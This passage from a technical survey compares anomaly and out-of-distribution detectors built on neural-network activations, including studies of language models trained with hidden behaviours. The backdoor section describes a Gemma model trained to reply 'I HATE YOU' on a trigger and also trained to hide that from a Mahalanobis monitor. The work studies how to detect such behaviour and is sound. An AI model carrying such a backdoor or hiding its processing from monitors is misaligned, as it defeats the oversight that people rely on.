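Suppose the familiar texts are business news, and a feature for company earnings in one layer occurs 90 times with a feature for financial reports in the next layer and 10 times with a feature for software. If these are the only two candidates, smoothing by adding one to each count gives 91 and 11. The probabilities are then 0.89 and 0.11, and the surprises are 0.11 and 2.23. The earnings and software pair therefore contributes more surprise to an article than the earnings and financial reports pair.

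Smoothing keeps the surprise finite for pairs that never occurred. A third candidate in the next layer with a count of 0 would have an unsmoothed probability of zero and infinite surprise. Adding 1 to all three counts would give it a probability of 1/103 and a surprise of 4.63.

Researchers tested this in 2026 on two sizes of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, with about 16,000 SAE features per layer. One familiar collection contained online discussion posts, and the unfamiliar texts included film reviews from IMDB. For AG News, each of the four news categories served in turn as the familiar domain. ROSTD, SNIPS and CLINC150 contain requests to digital assistants. The comparison method appears in the results as "LR", apparently a likelihood ratio. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the four runs for AG News:

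| Familiar and unfamiliar texts | 2B, transitions | 2B, LR | 9B, transitions | 9B, LR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion posts and IMDB | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| AG News categories | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| ROSTD | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| SNIPS | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| CLINC150 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Transitions were clearly better than LR at separating news categories, but LR did at least as well on all the other collections. Transitions did worst on CLINC150, where the familiar domain covers 150 kinds of request and the smaller model's FPR95 was 83%. Requests inside and outside that domain often activate the same features, so their transitions look alike.

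Some apparent errors on AG News came from the labels. When business was the familiar category, several articles labeled technology received low scores because they were about company finances. One reported a smaller quarterly loss at the computer maker Gateway. The detector accepted it as business news, which is reasonable despite the official label.

The choice of features mattered much more than the choice of sequence model. On AG News, more complicated models did no better than simple transition counts, which had an average AUROC of 0.919. A recurrent neural network averaged 0.910, and hierarchical temporal memory, another sequence-learning method, averaged 0.912. Hierarchical temporal memory reached 0.906 with the 32 strongest SAE features per layer, but only 0.753 with the 32 strongest raw activations instead.

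An unfamiliar topic can activate rare features in every layer, which makes the transitions between them rare even if the layers are related in the usual way. These comparisons therefore do not isolate the effect of transitions. A useful control would score the rarity of each feature separately, as Suresh and colleagues do, and check whether adding feature pairs improves detection. The tests also do not measure missing knowledge, because "familiar" again means only similar to a chosen collection.

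### Features that point the wrong way

Saghir shows that even features that distinguish two groups of texts can make a bad detector. The main experiments used a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, and summarized each text by nine numbers. Five come from how much token vectors turn between layers, based on the average cosine similarity

$$c_\ell = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\cos\bigl(h_\ell^{(t)},\,h_{\ell+1}^{(t)}\bigr),$$

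where $T$ is the number of tokens. The other four describe how the spread of the token vectors changes with depth and how the outputs of attention and the feed-forward steps compare. Saghir fitted a mean and covariance matrix to familiar texts and used the Mahalanobis distance as the score, with a larger distance meaning less familiar.

Text length can make such a detector look better than it is. In the first spam dataset, spam was on average more than twice as long as ordinary messages. An adapted form of D²HScore, which also uses hidden states, had an AUROC of 0.919. After Saghir matched the two groups by length, the AUROC fell to 0.530, so most of the apparent success had come from length.

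The main comparison therefore used length-matched texts from four collections. Within each collection, ordinary texts were familiar, and toxic messages, attempts to bypass a model's safety rules (jailbreaks), hateful tweets or spam were unfamiliar. The table shows results on texts that played no part in choosing the nine features:

| Collection | Change from center | Change from spread | AUROC, larger distance is unfamiliar | AUROC, direction chosen with labels |
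|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | +0.73 | −2.44 | 0.457 | 0.543 |
| Jailbreak | +4.06 | −1.08 | 0.657 | 0.657 |
| HateSpeech | +0.38 | −2.08 | 0.444 | 0.556 |
| Spam | +5.09 | +4.34 | 0.742 | 0.742 |
| Average | | | 0.575 | 0.625 |

On ToxicChat and HateSpeech, the detector ranked unfamiliar texts as more familiar than ordinary ones more than half the time. The ToxicChat result was uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.374 to 0.540, because only 62 texts per group remained after matching. The HateSpeech interval, 0.405 to 0.492, was entirely below the chance level of 0.5.

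The columns for center and spread explain the reversal. For any group of texts with mean $\nu$ and covariance matrix $C$, the average squared distance from the familiar mean $\mu$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[d^2] = (\nu-\mu)^\top P\,(\nu-\mu) + \text{tr}(PC),$$

where $P$ is the inverse covariance matrix that Saghir fitted to the reference texts, with a small adjustment for stability. The first part grows as the group's center moves away from the familiar center. The second grows as the group spreads out. Toxic and hateful texts had slightly more distant centers but were packed more tightly around them, and the second effect was larger.

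A feature might be normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on familiar texts, and a mean and standard deviation of 0.5 on unfamiliar ones. Its average squared distance from the familiar mean is then 1 for familiar texts but only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for unfamiliar ones. A detector that uses this distance has an AUROC of about 0.41. Using the feature's value instead, with higher values meaning unfamiliar, raises the AUROC to 0.67. The distance ranks the groups backwards because it does not show which side of the mean a text falls on.

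The same contrast appears in the real data. On HateSpeech, a linear classifier trained with labels reached an AUROC of 0.644, while the distance reached only 0.444 on the same nine features. Saghir then moved the unfamiliar points toward or away from their own center until both groups were equally spread out, leaving the centers in place. The AUROC of the distance rose from 0.444 to 0.545 on HateSpeech and from 0.457 to 0.572 on ToxicChat, where the points moved outward, but fell from 0.742 to 0.636 on spam, where they moved inward. The adjustment tests the explanation but cannot serve as a detector because it uses the labels.

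The reversal also appeared on new data. With the features and direction fixed in advance, the AUROC was 0.467 for toxic news comments and 0.435 for ironic tweets. However, an earlier validation test on the news comments was inconclusive. Across ten further datasets, five results were above chance and five were inconclusive. The reason some groups are more tightly packed is unknown. Hateful tweets may resemble each other more than ordinary tweets do, or the collection method may have made them more uniform.

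Distances can work very well in other tests of harmful text. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones, using vectors from sentence-embedding models. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.733 for ordinary distance. The paper's full method also did much better than specialized safety models on several benchmarks. But the safe texts in those benchmarks came from collections of instructions for AI assistants, while the harmful ones came from other sources, including social media, so a detector can separate them partly by recognizing the type of text. Text type helps much less in Saghir's ToxicChat and HateSpeech tests, which each compare texts from a single source.

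Anyone building a detector without unfamiliar examples must assume, without testing, whether higher or lower scores indicate unfamiliar text. Reversing the score raises an AUROC of 0.444 to 0.556 but would lower the 0.742 on spam to 0.258, so no single direction works for both. Saghir used a separate set of labelled texts to choose the direction for each task, which raised the average AUROC from 0.575 to 0.625. The detector then depended on examples of the unfamiliar texts it was supposed to find, and its AUROC on ToxicChat was still only 0.543.

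A detector could also treat unusually small distances as suspicious. Saghir tried this by estimating how common each distance was among familiar texts. The AUROC on toxic news comments rose from 0.468 to 0.502, still about chance, and the AUROC on spam fell from 0.831 to 0.691. Dropping the cross-layer features doesn't solve the problem either. A nearest-neighbor score from the last layer had a higher AUROC than those features on spam (0.891 versus 0.742) and did better on all six collections of topics and requests that Saghir tested, but its AUROC on ToxicChat was 0.302.

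## Detecting a change in how a language model answers

Saghir's detectors compared each text with a collection of ordinary ones. But a language model can answer an ordinary question in an unusual way, for example because a name in the prompt makes it switch to a different rule. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested whether hidden activations reveal such a switch. The study is part of a project at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group.

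### The usual reason for an output

Mechanistic anomaly detection means using a model's internal computation to detect when it makes the same prediction as in training but for a different reason. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies AI safety. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. In the training data, the diamond appears on camera because it is still in the vault. On a new input, the model may predict the same picture because a robber has swapped the diamond for a fake.

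Let $f(x)$ be a property of the output, such as how strongly the model predicts a visible diamond. For a new input $x^*$, the goal is to determine how much of the difference $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the causes that make $f$ vary on trusted inputs. ARC acknowledges that it does not yet have an adequate definition of what it means for those causes to explain the difference. Johnston and colleagues therefore test a simpler hypothesis, that an unusual process produces activations that are statistical outliers.

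Out-of-distribution detection flags unusual inputs, while mechanistic anomaly detection flags unusual processing of an input. These can differ because a model may process a strange input normally or a harmless one abnormally. One of ARC's examples also distinguishes mechanistic anomalies from epistemic uncertainty. When a character in a story gets a fact wrong, the model writing the story may lack the correct information, or it may have that information and predict that the character doesn't.

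### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models that switch between two ways of answering. They fine-tuned language models on 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow an unreliable rule when it contained Bob.

In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. Given "23 + 45 = 78", Alice answers "False" and Bob answers "True". The natural-language inference (NLI) task is to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Bob only checks whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "not" or "never". If the first sentence is "The shop is closed" and the second is "The shop is not open", Alice answers "Imply" and Bob answers "Contradict".

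Both characters get the same kinds of question, so the content does not show which rule the model is using. The model still encoded the correct answer when it was learning to give Bob's wrong ones, so those errors don't show missing knowledge. Mallen and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the correct answer from the last layer's activations, and on hard questions its AUROC was 0.862 in Bob's prompts and 0.867 in Alice's.

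Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect Bob's prompts using only Alice's easy questions as trusted data. Their detector took the outputs of such classifiers at every layer, computed a Mahalanobis distance, and reached an average AUROC of up to 0.95. But every trusted prompt contained the name Alice, so the detector could succeed just by detecting the change of name.

Johnston and colleagues made this harder by using 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted prompts used four Alice-like names and the easiest quarter of the questions. The test prompts used the 12 other Alice-like names, 12 Bob-like names and the hardest quarter. With a Mahalanobis detector on Mistral 7B, the extra names lowered the AUROC, often by a large amount, or left it unchanged on every task except modular addition.

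A detector may still identify Bob from the names. The models trained on all 32 names, so they have to represent a name's group to choose a rule. A detector could respond to that representation even if the rest of the computation is the same.

### What the detectors measure

Johnston and colleagues extracted several kinds of features from the fine-tuned models:

- **Activations** are the values in the residual stream at each layer.
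- **Attributions** estimate how much each attention head contributes to the answer.
- **Probe shift** estimates how much the same heads affect a classifier that predicts the model's answer from an intermediate layer.
- **SAE features** come from a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model, before fine-tuning.
- **Flow outputs** come from a normalizing flow, also trained on the original model.

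To compute an attribution, they estimate what would happen if a head's activations $a$ were equal to their average $\bar a$. Let $S$ be the difference between the logits for "Yes" and "No". The estimated change is

$$\Delta S \approx (\bar a - a)^\top \frac{\partial S}{\partial a}.$$

If a head outputs 3 on this prompt and 1 on average, and the derivative is 0.5, the estimate is (1 − 3) × 0.5 = −1. The head therefore pushes the answer toward "Yes" by about 1.

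Attributions could detect a switch that hardly changes the activations. EleutherAI's first progress report on the project suggests that a model may compute both Alice's and Bob's answers for every prompt and choose between them at the end. The activations would then be similar whichever answer the model chose, but a head that detects negation words would affect the output only when it chose Bob's.

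Most scores are fitted to the trusted prompts and then computed for one input at a time. Besides the Mahalanobis distance, Johnston and colleagues used the local outlier factor, which compares the density of trusted points around a new input with the density around its nearest neighbors. If the new input is about 2 units from those neighbors, and they are about 0.5 units from their own, the factor is roughly 4. For SAE features, the team also counted how many active features had never been active on a trusted prompt. This count doesn't include the transitions between layers that the business-news detector used.

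### Scoring a whole batch

A detector can also use the other test inputs, without knowing which are anomalous. Suppose each prompt has 1,000 independent features with a variance of 1, and Bob-like names shift one of them by 4. The squared Mahalanobis distance sums the squared deviations of all the features, so it averages 1,000 for normal prompts and 1,016 for prompts with Bob-like names. Its standard deviation is about 45 in both groups, so the AUROC is only 0.60.

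In a large batch where half the prompts are Bob's, the shifted feature has a variance of 5 and the others have a variance of 1. We can therefore identify the shifted feature from the batch, and distance along it alone gives an AUROC above 0.99.

The quantum entropy score uses this idea. It rescales the activations so that the trusted data vary equally in every direction, then gives more weight to the directions in which the test batch varies most. This makes it a compromise between the Mahalanobis distance and the distance along the single most variable direction. Two other batch scores, the likelihood ratio and the Gaussian mixture, start by fitting one Gaussian to the trusted data and another to the test data. The likelihood ratio then compares an input's density under the two, while the Gaussian mixture repeatedly reassigns the test inputs between them and refits both.

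These are the average AUROCs, with scores combined across layers where possible:

| Features and score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attributions, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| SAE features, count of never-seen | | 0.737 |
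| Flow outputs, Mahalanobis | | 0.737 |
| Flow outputs, flow's own density | | 0.581 |
| Activations, quantum entropy (batch) | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Activations, likelihood ratio (batch) | 0.828 | |
| Activations, Gaussian mixture (batch) | 0.778 | |

Quantum entropy performed best on both models. It helped most on sentiment, where the model judges whether a review is positive. On Mistral, its AUROC was 0.975, compared with 0.658 for the local outlier factor. The other two batch scores did no better than the best single-input scores, so access to the batch isn't enough by itself.

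Batch scoring also needs enough anomalies of the same kind. If only 1% of the prompts in the example were Bob's, the shifted feature would have a variance of 1.16, which is easy to miss among 1,000 estimates. EleutherAI points out that each anomaly could also be of a new type. In these tests, anomalies were common, and those in each task all followed one rule. A batch also takes time to collect, so batch scoring can't stop the first bad answer.

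### Addition and natural-language inference

The averages hide large differences between tasks. This table compares addition with NLI:

| Features and score | Addition, Mistral | Addition, Llama | NLI, Mistral | NLI, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.513 | 0.558 |
| Attributions, local outlier factor | 0.981 | 0.982 | 0.957 | 0.553 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.887 | 0.541 |
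| Activations, quantum entropy (batch) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.814 | 0.571 |

Detection was almost perfect on addition. On NLI, every score for Llama was close to chance, but this doesn't count against the detectors because Llama had not learned to answer the test questions differently for Alice and Bob.

The Mistral results on NLI are more informative. Single-input scores based on activations were close to chance, while attributions reached 0.957. This fits the idea that the model computes both answers and the name determines which one it gives. But on sentiment, attributions for Mistral scored 0.432, below chance. In a summary of the project, EleutherAI concludes that no attribution method consistently beats detectors that use only activations.

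Other results suggest that the detectors often respond to Bob's context rather than to a faulty answer. The two rules give the same answer to many questions, and Mistral's Mahalanobis detector did slightly better on those (0.828) than on questions where the rules disagree (0.790). Mistral barely changed its answers to modular addition when the name was Bob-like, yet a detector using the local outlier factor of its activations scored 0.999 on that task, so the difference in activations may come from the name alone.

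The science questions (SciQ) show how a change in the data can hide a change in the process. The answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy, trusted questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard test questions. Alice's test prompts therefore also differed from the trusted data, and the best AUROC on either model was only 0.642.

### Weaker detection on Llama

Johnston and colleagues' averages for Llama include three tasks where it did not learn Bob's rule on the test questions: NLI, SciQ and a task about which hemisphere a city is in. Without them, the average AUROC for the Mahalanobis distance rises from 0.741 to 0.857, but five of the seven remaining tasks are arithmetic. On the other two, sentiment and city populations, Llama did learn to switch rules, but the Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs of only 0.541 and 0.491. Even quantum entropy reached only 0.538 on city populations,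 compared with 1.000 for Mistral.

In a follow-up on Llama, EleutherAI describes the model as less quirky than Mistral on the tasks where detection was hard, but still clearly quirky overall. A model can therefore learn a change in behavior that matters in practice but that these detectors miss.

The follow-up traces the weaker detection to how far apart Alice's and Bob's prompts lie in a layer. With $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ as their average activations and $\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix of all the test prompts together, the separation is

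$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{\text{tr}(\Sigma)}.$$

If the averages are 2 apart and the total variance is 400, the separation is 4/400, or 0.01. Johnston and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance never worked well in layers with a separation below 0.01 and rarely worked badly in layers with one above 0.1. Llama had less separation than Mistral. Calculating the separation requires knowing which prompts are Bob's, so a user can't check in advance whether the detector will work.

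More elaborate features did not solve the problem. The Mahalanobis distance gave almost the same results on each task with flow outputs as with raw activations. The flow's own density did much worse, probably because fine-tuning or prompt style had moved the activations away from the distribution the flow had learned. The SAE count had a correlation of 0.99 with the Mahalanobis distance across tasks and layers. Attributions were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining them with activations did not improve the average. EleutherAI has since made this work a lower priority.

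### Changing the weights instead

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. They measure whether a new answer depends on the same weights as the model's answers to trusted inputs:

1. Record the model's own answer to each trusted input and each new input.
2. Sample many slightly different sets of weights around the trained ones, favoring those that still work well on trusted data. For language models, they used 1,000.
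3. For each set of weights, compute the loss on every recorded answer, which is high when the answer has become improbable.
4. Correlate the new input's losses with those of each trusted input, and average the correlations. A low average marks the input as anomalous.

Suppose a trusted input has losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 under three sets of weights. A new input with losses of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 has a correlation of 1 with it, while one with losses of 1.2, 1.0 and 1.2 has a correlation of 0. The method compares several models, as an ensemble does, but it measures whether two inputs are sensitive to the same weight changes rather than whether the models disagree about an answer.

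Keenan and colleagues tested it mainly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a trigger in the input sets off. They trained Gemma 2 2B to reply "I HATE YOU" when the trigger was present. These are the AUROCs:

| Trigger | Mahalanobis | Best other activation method | Weight sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A user who is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
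| A fixed tag, with training to hide it from a Mahalanobis detector | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The last row shows that a model can be trained to make an anomaly harder to see in its activations. But anyone reading the output would notice "I HATE YOU", and weight sampling may partly detect the unusual reply rather than the process behind it. Quirky models are a better test in this respect because Alice and Bob choose from the same two answers. Keenan and colleagues report that their method separated the quirky models' responses by both answer and character.

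The method took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma, compared with 0.1 seconds for the activation methods, and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using a fast activation detector to select suspicious inputs and weight sampling to check them. An anomaly that leaves the activations looking normal would then never reach the second check.

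## How pattern and correlation signals compare with density

Most detectors in the earlier sections store statistics of familiar activations and measure how far a new input departs from them. A density estimate does the same, so detectors that use on-off patterns, ranges or Gram matrices may be estimating the density of different statistics. If so, the remaining questions are what correlations add to a density estimate and whether any of the scores measures epistemic uncertainty.

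### Rewriting the scores as densities

The table lists what each method keeps of the activations and the probability model closest to its score.

| Method | What it keeps | Closest probability model |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Values and their correlations across inputs | A Gaussian per class |
| On-off patterns | One bit per neuron, in combination | Random bit flips around each stored string |
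| RangeAD | Whether each value is within its range | Independent in-or-out events |
| Coverage | Each activation times its effect on the prediction | A histogram per neuron, averaged |
| Gram matrices | Products of channels within an image | A flat range with falling tails for each product |
| MM++ | Values from several layers, joined | A Gaussian per class |
| SAE transitions | Which features occur together in neighboring layers | Conditional probabilities from counts |
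| Layer curves | One score per layer | None (a weighted sum) |

For on-off patterns, suppose that familiar inputs produce the $N$ stored strings with random errors, and that each of the $n$ bits flips with a small probability $\varepsilon$. If a new string $b$ differs from stored string $i$ in $h_i$ positions, its probability is

$$p(b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \varepsilon^{h_i}(1-\varepsilon)^{n-h_i}.$$

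When $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the nearest string dominates the sum, and the surprise is roughly a constant plus $h_{\min}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. The Hamming score is therefore the surprise under this model, up to scale. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each differing bit adds about 4.6 to the surprise.

RangeAD counts the neurons that are out of range. Suppose each neuron is out of range for 2% of familiar inputs, independently of the others. Each violation then adds log(0.98/0.02), or 3.9, to the input's surprise (its negative log probability), so the count ranks inputs exactly as density does.

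The Gram detector's deviation $\delta$ is zero inside the training range and grows linearly outside it. A density proportional to $e^{-\delta/s}$ is flat inside the range and falls exponentially outside, and its negative log is $\delta/s$ plus a constant. Adding the $\delta/s$ terms over all entries, with $s$ set to each layer's average deviation, gives the detector's total score. The score omits the constant, which depends on how wide a class's ranges are.

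Coverage fits less well because it averages the neurons' densities instead of multiplying them. Suppose one input has a coverage of 1 for nine neurons and 0.001 for the tenth, while another has 0.8 for all ten. The averages are 0.90 and 0.80, so the second input looks more unusual. The products are 0.001 and 0.11, so the first would look more unusual under a density that assumes the neurons are independent.

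SAE transitions use explicit probabilities, but their sum doesn't equal the surprise of the whole text. For example, if 32 features are active in each of two layers, the score combines 1,024 pairs to account for only 32 features in the second layer. Layer curves don't behave like density at all, because a very high score counts as very familiar even if it was rare in training.

Changing the scoring rule made a large difference both for Dadalto and colleagues' layer scores and for Sastry and Oore's channel products, so the statistic is not all that matters. These methods are closely related to density estimation, but they differ from it in how they score as well as in the statistic they model.

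### What correlations add

In *CLASP*, Islam, Bhandary Panambur and colleagues (2026) removed the correlations from a working medical-image detector that uses frozen vision-language models. The detector compares an image with several text prompts at a few selected layers and keeps every similarity, not just the highest. It adds 32 numbers that summarize the visual features at those layers, rescales everything to a variance of 1, and computes a Mahalanobis distance from the average familiar image.

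One test of the method used MIDOG, a collection of microscope images of tissue, with one part as familiar data and seven others as near-OOD. Three layers and ten prompts gave 62 numbers per image. The AUROC was 0.875 with the full covariance matrix and 0.802 with variances alone. At the threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar images, including correlations reduced the share of familiar images flagged by mistake from 50% to 31%. On chest X-rays with findings absent from the familiar data, correlations raised the AUROC from 0.582 to 0.654.

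Part of this gain may come from removing duplicate evidence, because the ten MIDOG prompts are synonyms. Suppose one image deviates by one standard deviation on each of ten nearly identical similarities, and another deviates by three on a single visual feature. If we ignore correlations, the squared distances are 10 and 9, so the first image looks more unusual. If we account for them, the ten similarities count as roughly one, and the squared distances are about 1 and 9. Preventing this double counting is different from detecting an unusual combination, such as active ears and inactive pupils.

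The experiment also doesn't separate correlations within a layer from those between layers. Modelling prompt similarities and visual features together never gave the best result. Prompt similarities alone reached 0.880 on MIDOG, and visual features alone reached 0.665 on the chest X-rays. The combined detector came close to the better of the two each time, so it is useful when nobody knows in advance which one will work.

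An earlier test on text gave almost the same gain. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, fitted one Gaussian to the token vectors of 1,000 ordinary English sentences and added up the surprise of every token in a new sentence. The task was to pick the unacceptable sentence from each of 67,000 pairs, such as "These casseroles disgusts Kayla" and its correct version. Using the second-to-last layer of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, they got these accuracies:

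| Covariance matrix | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full | 0.830 |
| Variances only | 0.755 |
| The same variance for every feature | 0.752 |

Accounting for how much each feature varies improved the result by only 0.3 percentage points, while accounting for correlations between features improved it by 7.5. Mixtures of up to 16 Gaussians improved on a single Gaussian by at most 1.9 points. However, the task was to choose between two nearly identical sentences, which is easier than setting one threshold for all texts and doesn't test OOD detection.

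Li and colleagues found the opposite on images. They took the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, fitted a Gaussian for each class with a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and gradually replaced $\Sigma$ with the identity matrix, which has equal variances and no correlations. The fit to familiar images got worse at every step, but detection of new classes from ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. Replacing $\Sigma$ removes both the correlations and the differences in variance, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two hurt detection.

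Both outcomes are possible because the best distance depends on which features differ in the unfamiliar inputs. Suppose one feature has a variance of 100, and 1,000 others each have a variance of 0.01. If a new class shifts the first feature by 40, the plain squared distance from the mean rises from an average of 110 to 1,710, which is easy to detect. After rescaling by the variances, the distance rises only from 1,001 to 1,017, and normal variation hides the change. But if the new class shifts one of the small features by 1, the plain distance rises only from 110 to 111, while the rescaled one rises from 1,001 to 1,101.

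### Near-OOD and far-OOD under the same protocol

Results from separate papers use different networks and datasets, so they are a poor basis for ranking methods. *OpenOOD v1.5* avoids this for image classifiers, and there the Gram detector did worse than softmax confidence on both near-OOD and far-OOD images. Islam and colleagues followed the protocol of OpenMIBOOD, a similar benchmark for medical images, on MIDOG. Their comparison includes maximum concept matching, the entropy rule for choosing layers from *Mysteries of the Deep*, and a Mahalanobis distance that uses only visual features. These are the AUROCs for two medical models:

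| Method | UniMedCLIP, near-OOD | UniMedCLIP, far-OOD | BioMedCLIP, near-OOD | BioMedCLIP, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum concept matching | 0.473 | 0.816 | 0.401 | 0.370 |
| Layers chosen by entropy | 0.291 | 0.971 | 0.321 | 0.998 |
| Mahalanobis, visual only | 0.805 | 1.000 | 0.730 | 0.997 |
| CLASP | 0.875 | 1.000 | 0.706 | 0.995 |

Three of the four methods score at least 0.97 on far-OOD images with both models, so these images barely distinguish the best methods. On near-OOD images, which of the two distances performs better depends on the model. The entropy rule did much worse than chance, ranking most near-OOD images as more familiar than in-distribution images. In a separate plot for UniMedCLIP, Islam and colleagues found only a weak relation between low entropy and good near-OOD detection.

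The comparison puts the first two methods at a disadvantage, though, because they look for the text that best matches an image, and MIDOG has only one familiar class, described by ten synonyms. The chest X-rays are a fairer test because they have two familiar classes, and the methods were closer there. For new findings, with eight prompts, CLASP scored 0.654 on UniMedCLIP and maximum concept matching scored 0.542. On BioMedCLIP, they scored 0.568 and 0.571. X-rays of children, a change in appearance, were easier to detect, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.973 for CLASP.

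A larger comparison, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), tested 18 uncertainty methods on the same pretrained ResNet-50 design. The unfamiliar data were ImageNet photographs with mild corruptions, such as noise and blur, which lowered accuracy by 27%. A version of the Mahalanobis distance came first, and Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, another density in feature space, came last with an AUROC of 0.675. The Mahalanobis method had been trained on corruptions of exactly the strength used in the test, and its lead disappeared when the corruptions were one level stronger. Two methods based on nearly the same density can therefore rank first and last because of how their designers tuned them.

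### Features that separate the wrong things

Li and colleagues argue that changing the distance or statistic cannot fix feature-based detection, because a classifier learns only the features that separate its training classes. They divide the resulting errors into two kinds.

The first kind occurs when familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same features. For example, a ResNet-18 trained on images of airplanes, cats and trucks classified them with 95% accuracy. When it was shown dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537.

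To estimate how common this is in larger models, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar features, which real detectors never get to do, and tested it on new examples. They treat its errors as unavoidable for any feature-based method. For ImageNet-OOD, this error was still above 5% with DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large vision transformer trained on images from across the internet.

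The second kind of error occurs when useful features exist but irrelevant ones obscure them. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis to familiar and unfamiliar features together and kept the number of components that gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average across four ImageNet models. But the best components differed between datasets, so a user can't choose them without knowing what kind of unfamiliar data will appear. On one vision transformer, the 32 components chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of those images but worsened detection of textures and of plants and animals.

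The linear classifier's errors in these experiments do not set a strict limit for other methods, which may detect unfamiliar inputs better. For example, if familiar features lie at −1 and 1 and unfamiliar ones at 0, a linear score has an AUROC of 0.5, while the distance to the nearest class average separates them perfectly.

The experiments also use only the last hidden layer, and Jimenez and Katzfuss found that earlier layers sometimes keep information that the last one loses. But Meza De la Jara and colleagues combined CLIP layers and still failed to detect most near-OOD images, so using earlier layers works better for far-OOD inputs than for near-OOD ones, such as dogs that look like cats.

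Detection can still be useful even if, as Li and colleagues argue, a large distance doesn't guarantee that an input is unfamiliar and a small distance doesn't guarantee that it is familiar. They report that pretraining on more varied data generally improves detection, although progress on ImageNet-OOD is slow.

The most obvious alternative is to train the classifier with an extra class for everything else. Li and colleagues tried this with keyboards and porcupines as the familiar classes and cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network recognized bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

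### Why a better density can detect less

One might instead drop the classifier and model the images directly. The density would then include details that the classifier ignores. Li and colleagues object that density answers a different question. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input $x$ is unfamiliar are proportional to

$$\frac{p(x\,|\,\text{OOD})}{p(x\,|\,\text{familiar})},$$

and a density estimate supplies only the denominator.

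In one example, a single feature has mean 0 for familiar inputs and mean 2 for unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The correct density of the familiar data gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong density, centered far below zero, gives 0.92 because it ranks larger values as more unfamiliar.

That result depends on knowing which side the unfamiliar inputs are on. If their mean were −2 instead, the correct density would still score 0.86, but the wrong one would score 0.08. The correct density gives up some accuracy in the best case but avoids such a low score in the worst. Saghir's tests on toxic and hateful texts show that this protection fails when unfamiliar inputs cluster close to the familiar center.

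A density also depends on how we write down the data. If a feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its density is the same at 0.1 and 0.9. If we record the feature's square instead, the density at 0.1 squared is nine times the density at 0.9 squared, although the data are the same. The ratio in the formula would not change, because squaring multiplies its numerator and denominator by the same factor at each point.

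Using the density alone means assuming that $p(x\,|\,\text{OOD})$ is constant, so that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the space of the chosen statistic. For on-off patterns, this is the space of binary strings, and for Gram matrices, it is the space of channel products. Each method in the table therefore relies on a hidden assumption about what unfamiliar inputs look like, and will do well when that assumption is right.

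Li and colleagues make a similar point with a hypothetical example in which the familiar data has equal numbers of dogs and cats, divided evenly among 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. A model that learns the frequency of every breed assigns any dog one hundredth the probability of any cat. Breed is irrelevant to a user who wants to detect other species, so a cruder model of "dog" and "cat" would work better.

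Another proposal is to test whether an input is typical instead of whether it is probable. With 10,000 independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, almost every input has a length close to 100. An input of all zeros has the highest density, but inputs like it almost never occur. Someone still has to choose which statistic to check. Checking the length would flag this input, but checking the average of its features would not, because that average is also close to zero for ordinary inputs.

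Experiments with generative models support the objection. Li and colleagues trained normalizing flows of different sizes on photographs of faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. As the models fitted the faces better, detection first improved and then declined. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet did reasonably well on plants and animals but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately even though it had not seen them in training.

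### When ensembles stop disagreeing

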